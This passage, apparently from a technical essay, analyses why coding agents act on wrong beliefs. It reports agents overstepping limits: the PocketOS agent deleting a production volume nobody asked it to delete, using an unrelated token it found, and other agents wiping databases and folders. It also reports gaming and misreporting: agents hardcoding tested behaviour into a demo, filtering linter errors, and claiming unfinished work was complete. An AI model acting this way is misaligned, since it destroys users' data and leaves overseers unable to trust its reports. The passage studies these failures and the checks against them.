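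Ge and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between actions. When the agent withholds trust or predicts that a test will fail, it drafts three alternatives and executes the one with the most favourable forecast. This added 0.6 points for the largest model and 2.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Favouring optimistic forecasts is odd when the agent is trying to reproduce a bug, because the test is supposed to fail. In one Django task, the chosen action was forecast to pass the test, but the test failed and revealed the bug.

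### Predicting damage outside the repository

ANTE's forecasts cover only checks that the agent runs. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict failures in other services and libraries that depend on the code it is changing. In their tasks, every change passes its own repository's tests, so the agent gets no warning from local feedback.

To collect training data, Su and colleagues repeatedly restored a system to the same state, made a different change each time and recorded what broke. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 360 of these records. On 40 tasks in simulated systems the model hadn't seen, the number of services left broken fell from 0.600 to 0.363 per task. On real libraries, it fell from 0.387 to 0.309. They acknowledge that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to show that learning from recorded consequences caused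 the improvement.

The trained predictor complements a dependency graph because it was better at finding failures along links the graph had missed, like the one through `steps.json`. The graph was better at finding failures along the links it contained. The predictor still missed many of the hidden failures outside the graph's links. On real libraries, its F1 for these was 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the graph.

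A prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful. Suppose updating a dependent service in advance costs c and leaving it broken costs d. If β is the predicted chance that the change will break the service, the agent should update it when

β > c / d

The scoring for these tasks deducts 0.05 for an update and 0.25 for a broken service, so the agent should update a service when its risk of breaking is above 20%. An agent that predicts a 50% risk when the true risk is 90% still correctly updates the service, while one that predicts 10% when the true risk is 30% makes a smaller error but wrongly skips the update. This helps explain why Su and colleagues found that forecast accuracy alone didn't determine how good the agent's decisions were.

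They also found that checking every dependent service could work better than relying on the predictor when checks used few resources. Prediction is more useful when execution is slow. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied machine-learning tasks in which a single run can take nine hours. Given two candidate programs and a description of the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better one 61.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their agent uses such predictions to discard weaker candidates, then runs the promising ones. It reached its results six times faster than an agent that ran everything, and its final results were 6% better. The model can help decide which nine-hour run to start first, but at 61.5% accuracy it isn't reliable enough to replace a test that takes ten seconds.

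## Destructive commands aimed at the wrong target

A syntax check can confirm that a delete command is valid, but not that it will delete the right thing. `rm -rf build` deletes the folder named `build` in the agent's current directory, along with everything in it. If the agent is in the project it intends to clean, that folder may hold only files the computer can regenerate in a minute, but if it is in a different project, the command may delete the only copy of somebody's work.

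If c is the text of a command and e is its surroundings, such as the current folder, the settings and the credentials, the command acts on

x = ref(c, e)

The agent wrote the command c, so it knows what c says, but it usually has to infer part of e. If its estimate ê is wrong, the agent expects to act on ref(c, ê) but acts on something else, and the text of the command is the same in either case.

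Databases have the same problem. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy where developers test changes first. The two usually run the same software and have the same table names, so the only visible difference may be an address, an ID or a password. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how an agent given a request about one database field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production.

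### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours after an agent deleted the company's production database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence for Friday 24 April 2026:

1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging.
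2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete a volume. The request contained the token and the volume's ID but didn't name an environment.
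5. Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

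When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation given on request still needs to be tested, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details that came from the chatbot. The reply begins by quoting an instruction never to guess, so the word "guessed" may have come from there. The agent plausibly did believe that the deletion would affect only staging, since it was working there and had no apparent reason to destroy production.

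The agent may have mistaken a production volume's ID for a staging volume's, or the two environments may have shared a volume. Crane has said that they shared one, so a deletion meant for staging reached production. Railway hasn't confirmed this in its own account of the incident, but its API description does allow for sharing. In *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, the customer mattijsdp quotes its statement that a new volume can go to every environment, but found that this option didn't work as described.

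Running the read-only command `railway volume list` would probably have exposed a mistaken ID. The output a customer posted in *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard* shows the project and environment, the service each volume is attached to, and how much data the volume holds. The agent might have had to check both environments to notice that they shared a volume.

### Other mistakes about scope

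Crane believed the token could only manage domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane's post says that Railway had no way to restrict a token. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, however, lists narrower types of token, including one for a single project that can be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

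Railway's chief executive was wrong about the API too. When Crane reported the deletion, the chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The API deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a production volume through the same API call. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee answered that the call deletes permanently and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

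The agent took a destructive step nobody had requested, used a credential nobody had given it for that purpose, and didn't check the target. Crane had left a token with unrestricted permissions where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside the volume. Railway let a single request delete a production database with no delay. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy production environments.

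### What Railway recovered

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". PocketOS had relied on the three-month-old backup for two days until the recovery, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

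The belief that the backups were gone was also false. Abdelwahab explains that the API call had made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The lasting harm was the disruption and manual work, not the permanent loss that early reports described.

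### Three more deletions

Three reports from the following months describe similar mistakes by Claude models. Each is based on one Reddit user's description of events, so the beliefs in the table are inferred from what the agents reportedly did.

| Incident | Apparent belief | Fact | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July, database | The database was disposable | It was the live production database | Compare its address with production's, or count its users |
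| August, home directory | The folder was a misplaced backup | It was the user's home directory | Compare the folder with the home directory |
| September, project files | The old copy contained only copies | 614 of its folders led to other folders, including live ones | List the links, or count the files before deleting |

The July report comes from Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), on the Russian site SecurityLab. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can do this by wiping a scratch database and rebuilding the structure there from a folder of saved changes. The agent gave the scratch database the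 same address as the production database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns developers not to do.

Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared completely because the folder of saved changes was too old to include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

Antipov describes the error as mistaking production for a temporary environment. An agent could also have run the same command knowing the address was production, if it thought Prisma would only read from it. Comparing addresses wouldn't catch that mistake about the command's effect, but reading the documentation would.

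In the August case, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup on a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* suggests that the agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which `/c/Users/` is the same folder as `C:\Users\`. The agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. The developer wrote that the agent had deleted the "entire drive", but this command would delete only the user's profile folder. Another Tom's Hardware report that month, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, attributes a similar loss to a collision between variable names.

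The September deletion involved Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another folder elsewhere on the disk. In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), Antipov (2026) reports that a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or copy, of a project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, and the script followed them and deleted files in the live project.

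The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 came from the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds. The script also damaged the folder holding the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current remote copy. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the losses. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post.

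A dry run, which lists what a script would delete without deleting it, could have exposed this mistake even if the agent did not know about junctions, because it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror held.

All these checks take little effort, but an agent that is sure of its target has no reason to run them. It would be safer for the harness to require one before every large deletion.

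### Are these failures of belief at all?

Madden, who works on Prisma, argues that such disasters "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures. Many commenters on PocketOS instead blamed Crane for giving an agent a way to reach production. On either view, the agent's beliefs hardly matter, because a sensible set-up would prevent a mistake from doing this much damage.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. For these incidents, let W be 1 if the agent is wrong about the target, A be 1 if it has the access to destroy that target, and U be 1 if nobody can undo the damage. Permanent loss then requires

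W × A × U = 1

If any factor is 0, there is no permanent loss, so all three are necessary. Bad permissions explain why a wrong belief could destroy the database, but they don't explain why the agent tried to delete it. The same permissions were presumably in place during other tasks, when nothing went wrong.

U turned out to be 0 at PocketOS, so the company got its data back. If the volume belonged to production alone, a staging-only token would have made A 0 and also prevented the disruption. If the two environments shared the volume, as Crane has said, such a token might not have protected it. The role of W is less certain, because nobody has corrected the agent's belief and rerun the decision. The agent would probably have stopped if it had known it was about to delete the production database, but it had already chosen to delete something without being asked. Even if the agent had been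 right about the scope, PocketOS might still have lost a staging volume.

In a Railway support thread, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes making the same Prisma mistake that the agent made in July, and doesn't mention an agent. This customer had no backups, and Railway replied automatically that it couldn't restore the data. Another Railway thread, yousefnijim's *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, reports the same mistake. The tool evidently makes the error easy for anyone, which supports Madden. The difference between azarapersi's outcome and the July developer's supports the case for backups. But in each case somebody supplied the wrong address, and with the right one, Prisma would have wiped only a scratch database.

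### Limiting access when the belief stays wrong

Restricting access prevents damage without anyone having to know which belief is false, so it is a better first defence than trying to correct every belief. But the agent still doesn't know it has the wrong target. An agent convinced it is deleting a staging volume could read "permission denied" as a problem with its credentials and look for better ones. The PocketOS agent did something close to this when it responded to a credential problem by searching for a token. A restricted token therefore protects production only if the agent can't find a more powerful one. An agent that keeps a false record can also go wrong again on later tasks, as Peng and colleagues' experiment with saved records showed.

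Some tasks also require the access that makes the mistake possible. In September, the agent was repairing the project whose files it deleted, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It needed permission to change those files, so confining it to the project would not have been enough to prevent the deletion. A limit on bulk deletion would have suited the task better. The August task did not require such access, because making a backup involves reading the home directory but not deleting it.

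A confirmation prompt helps only if it reaches somebody who knows the answer or if it includes the missing fact. An agent asked "Are you sure?" will answer from the same wrong belief. Madden adds that tools often print the option that overrides a warning, and that agents then use it. A message such as "This volume holds the production database and is in use" would be harder to misread.

Prisma 8, which Madden presents as the remedy, compares the target with what the agent expected. Each database carries a marker with the version of its structure, each migration specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma refuses to run the migration if the two don't match. It also has no scratch database, so the July mistake can't happen. But if staging and production are on the same version, the marker alone won't show which is which.

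Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. This changes U but not W. In a later thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer describes deleting a volume that a development database was still using. The volume still existed and was scheduled for permanent deletion in July, although the customer had trouble recovering the data. Under the old API rule, the volume would have been deleted immediately.

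A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but a team might not notice for weeks that a rarely used archive is gone. Backups can protect against late discovery if the credential that deletes the data can't delete them too, but they restore only what existed when they were made. Without Railway's recovery, PocketOS would have lost three months of data.

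### Why these reports can't give a rate

The number of published reports, R, depends on three things:

R = N × p × r

Here N is the number of deletions agents carry out, p is the chance that one hits the wrong target and does damage, and r is the chance that somebody publishes the result. Ten reports could come from a million deletions with p at one in a thousand and r at 1%, or from 100 million deletions with p at one in a million and r at 10%. The risk per deletion is a thousand times higher in the first case, but the reports look the same.

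N is unknown but probably large and growing. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create 60% of new databases at Supabase, which hosted the July database. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. These figures don't count deletions, but they show how quickly the amount of work can change. So more reports in September than in May wouldn't necessarily mean that agents had become more dangerous.

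Incidents also differ greatly in how likely they are to be published. The AI Incident Database has an entry on PocketOS that reproduces a press report. The OECD's collection has another, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" even though Railway recovered the data. The customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier wrote a support request. A developer who restores a deleted folder from a backup in five minutes may tell nobody.

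Even the count of harmful deletions is uncertain, because users can't always tell what deleted their files. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the first user reports losing about 240 GB from a folder where they had redirected their Windows downloads. Others added their own cases. One reports that a friend's Documents folder emptied on the day the friend first installed and used Codex, but the timing doesn't establish that Codex was the cause.

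Hosting companies that delay deletions could produce better figures by recording which deletions came from agents and how many of those the customer reversed. Some reversals would be changes of mind and some mistakes would go unnoticed, but the companies would at least know how many deletions agents had made.

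## How wrong beliefs survive tests and completion reports

People notice a deleted production database within hours. A program that refunds the wrong customers can run for months, because nothing crashes, the tests pass and the agent has reported that the job is done. Feedback corrects a wrong belief of this sort only if it meets four conditions:

- It observes the fact that the agent is wrong about.
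- It comes from a source that doesn't share the agent's error.
- It reaches the agent.
- It changes what the agent does next.

### A misread refund rule

Suppose a shop's written policy promises a full refund on goods returned within 14 days of delivery. An agent reads the policy, takes the 14 days to run from the date of the order, and writes this:

```
def refund(order, today):
    if (today - order.ordered).days <= 14:
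        return order.price
    return 0
```

It then writes a test:

```
def test_refund():
    order = Order(price=80, ordered=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivered=date(2026, 3, 6))
    assert refund(order, date(2026, 3, 15)) == 80   # day 14
    assert refund(order, date(2026, 3, 16)) == 0    # day 15
```

The test runs every line of the function, checks both sides of the deadline, and passes. But the test's last line is wrong too, because on 16 March the customer has had the goods for only ten days and should get 80 euros back.

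Suppose someone at the shop writes an acceptance test from the policy, without looking at the agent's code. In this test, the customer returns the same order on 18 March, 12 days after delivery, so the correct refund is 80 euros. The function counts 17 days from the order date and returns 0, so the test fails.

This works only because the test's author read the policy. An author who relied on the agent's summary would have repeated the mistake. The test must also use an order that took a few days to arrive, because both readings give the same answer when goods arrive the day they are ordered.

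If the agent misreads a rule with probability m, and the test's author makes the same mistake in a share s of those cases, the probability that the error occurs and survives a well-chosen test is m · s. When one agent writes both the code and the test in one session, s is close to 1. If two authors err independently and each misreads the rule 10% of the time, s is at most 10%, and the probability is at most 1%. If two copies of one model write the code and the test, s is probably between these values, since the same sentence may confuse both.

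SWE-Clar's separate quiz on the requirements could expose this misreading, because its judge has reference answers. Asking the agent to predict whether its own test will pass, then running the test, would miss the misreading because the prediction would be correct.

If a colleague later corrects the function, the agent's test starts to fail, and an agent that trusts the test may put the mistake back. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations in such tests can redirect a repair. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) report in *Multi-step SWE* that Qwen 3.8 Max, while working on mail software, reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace gave the correct order.

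### Tests written by a second agent

In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a test from the bug report without seeing the fix. The harness accepted the test only if it failed on the unfixed code, and then locked the test. Another agent revised the fix using the test's output. Both agents ran on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, except in one condition where GPT-5.6-sol wrote the tests.

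| Source of the test | SWE-bench Verified issues resolved |
| --- | --- |
| No separate test | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |

Separating the roles made Qwen's results worse. Qwen produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for only 22.2% of issues, so the repair agent was often trying to pass an incorrect test. Training raised that share to 62.2%. Together, the two trained agents resolved 72.6% of issues, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without tests.

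Giving the test writer the specification seems to matter more than making it a separate agent. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude models wrote small Python functions from short tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from the ticket and an instruction to cover edge cases, either with or without the full specification. Access to the specification made the final code correct 38 percentage points more often. In another comparison, the tests caught 27 of 30 bugs when the test writer had the specification as a plain paragraph, and 2 of 30 when it had to plan its tests without a specification. Doubling the number of tests barely helped.

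Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets left out important rules, which made a specification more likely to help. The specification made no difference on algorithmic problems with complete descriptions. A specification may also not be enough to catch harder faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the models had explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults.

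### Feedback about something else

An independent test can be correct and still miss the relevant fact. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests whose source they couldn't see. The tests ran against a demo application, because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it.

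In seven of those 12 runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo and left the matching parts of the library unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the tests still passed. One agent reported a finished table with sorting, selection and resizing, but had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The agents without access to the 222 tests built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. The agents' own unit tests didn't cover what happens when somebody uses the table. One of these agents considered a browser test and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

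Business rules are especially easy to break without getting an error. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in a company's management software got an error for a bad import or a wrong field name but not for breaking a company policy, and it almost always reported success.

### Feedback that is lost or ignored

Sometimes the agent discards feedback before reading it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked", so it would not have seen any errors listed on other lines. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

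Agents also explain away warnings. In one run that Zeng and colleagues examined, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In 26% of all failed steps in that study, the agent reported specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway.

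### "Done" with nothing done

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, August 2026), a monograph, retells a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an earlier attempt at a task. The agent found a working copy with no unfinished edits and a task list with nearly every step ticked off, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. Jarmak describes its "done" as "true about its context and false about the repository".

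This is a single anecdote, but a plausible one. The task list and the clean working copy both came from the same failed attempt, so their agreement was no extra evidence that the work existed. In Jarmak's own system, a controller once gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code. An automatic check inspected the repository, rather than asking the agent whether it was on the right branch, and blocked one agent's commit.

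Jarmak's rule is that confirmation should come from the system that owns the state, not from a second summary by the agent. For a code change, that means reading the repository's diff and running the tests there. For a database change, it means looking at the database's new schema.

The observation also has to come from the version the agent is reporting on. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new build hadn't started. *Loop Engineering* (2026) therefore proposes tying evidence of completion to an exact revision of the code.

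Jarmak's rule would have caught the agent that changed nothing, but it wouldn't catch the refund error, because the function exists in the repository and its test passes.

### What agents demonstrate and what they deliver

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds or improves another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten tasks the coding agent starts from an empty folder, in ten it adds features to an existing product, and in five it tries to raise a score on an established benchmark.

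In the first 20 tasks, the builder gets the full written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions, get scores and feedback on the examples, and revise. The harness then freezes the final version and runs it on six hidden cases, some of which test clauses of the requirement that the examples don't cover. A language model grades the results out of 100.

The best of five builders averaged 19.1 on new agents and 31.6 on added features. In 11 runs, the builder finished with a new agent that scored at least 90 on the examples, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Qwen3.6 built a database agent that scored 96 on its two examples by looking for phrases from them and running queries written for them. The agent failed all six hidden cases, five of them with the message "Unknown case type: None".

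Some of the gap arises because the hidden cases deliberately cover more of the requirement than the examples do. But on the five benchmark-score tasks, where the examples and hidden cases came from the same pool, an average gain of 13.1 points on the examples still shrank to 1.8 on the hidden cases.

Better feedback didn't reliably help. In eight of ten feature tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro received feedback naming a violated requirement and delivered an agent that still violated it. With an instruction to write and run more test cases, the score for PDF translation went from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between runs. The score for making slides barely changed.

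Wang and colleagues also compared 61 final reports from builders with the builders' own records. Builders claimed completion in 40 of the reports, and the records contradicted nine of those. In four of the nine, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial completion or failure.

### How much a completion report is worth

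Studies give very different rates of false reports, partly because they check the reports against different things.

| Study | Reports checked against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The builder's own records | Records contradicted 9 of 61 reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Session records, claim by claim | 162 of 435 reports had a false or unsupported claim |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mostly hidden tests | 57% of steps reported complete, with no stated gap, had failed |

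A report can agree with everything in the agent's records and still be wrong, as in the refund example. Hidden tests can expose that error, which a comparison with the records would miss.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine models through chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests, in which each step built on the agent's earlier code. Agents failed 65% of steps. They reported completion without naming a gap in 52% of the failed steps and 73% of the passed ones. The chance that a step reported this way had failed is therefore

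(0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 57%

On average, a report of completion lowered the chance that a step had failed only from 65% to 57%. For Claude Opus 5.5 the chance fell from 43% to 26%, but for Grok 4.7 it fell only from 86% to 82%. A step counted as failed if it missed any check, so some of these reports may have been nearly right.

Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues gave each finished patch to a fresh agent running on the same model and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. The agent could read the code but not run it.

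| Model, on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Estimated chances of success for correct and incorrect patches overlapped almost completely. When the reviewer was told to look for bugs first, the share of incorrect patches it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, confidence fell about equally for correct and incorrect patches, so the prompt made the model more cautious without helping it tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more for incorrect patches, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

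### Honest and knowingly false reports

A false report is honest if the agent believed it, and knowingly false if the agent had already worked out that it was false. By Jarmak's account, the agent that resumed the empty attempt was honest, because everything it had seen supported its report.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the agent believed its own report. In AgentSWE, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that all citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had given both examples 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations. Qwen3.6 had access to that feedback, but this doesn't show whether it overlooked the feedback, believed it had since fixed the problem, or knowingly misreported the result.

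If the agent acknowledged the failure in its reasoning before writing the report, that would be much stronger evidence that it knew the report was false. Yang and colleagues built their classification from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Such an admission helps identify a bad claim but, like other explanations given afterwards, is weak evidence of what the agent believed when it made the claim. Yang and colleagues don't try to judge intent.

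An experimenter could restate the contrary evidence just before the agent writes its report. If the agent then changed its claim, it had probably overlooked the evidence. If it didn't, it could be either mistaken or knowingly making a false claim. The remedy depends on which it is, because better information can correct an honest mistake but may not stop an agent from misreporting what it already knows.

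### Which check catches which error

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests | A misreading that the test's author doesn't share | Anything the tests don't exercise, such as an unused library |
| Fresh inspection of the system | Missing changes, the wrong branch, an old version in production | A misread requirement that the agent implemented as it intended |
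| Human review | A conflict with what the reviewer knows but nobody wrote down | The reviewer's own false beliefs, and claims accepted without checking |

A second agent can do some of the inspection. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a session's records and guidance based on common reporting errors. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 59.7% when they simply asked it to find any. About one in eleven of the claims it flagged was a false alarm. But the model compares claims with records, so it would have no reason to question a true statement that the refund tests passed. Jarmak cautions that a fresh reviewer may have the same training biases as the agent that wrote the code, or read the same misleading documentation.

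Human reviewers can be overconfident too. Jarmak cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people using an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. Checking every claim by hand would take up much of the time the agent saves, so Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers focus on the claims they rely on when deciding what to merge, deploy or build on.

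All three checks can miss an error that the user shares. In the earlier example of the online shop's retry module, an acceptance test based on the user's mistaken belief would pass, inspecting the repository would show the module in place, and the user would approve it. Somebody would have to check the request logs to discover the double charges.
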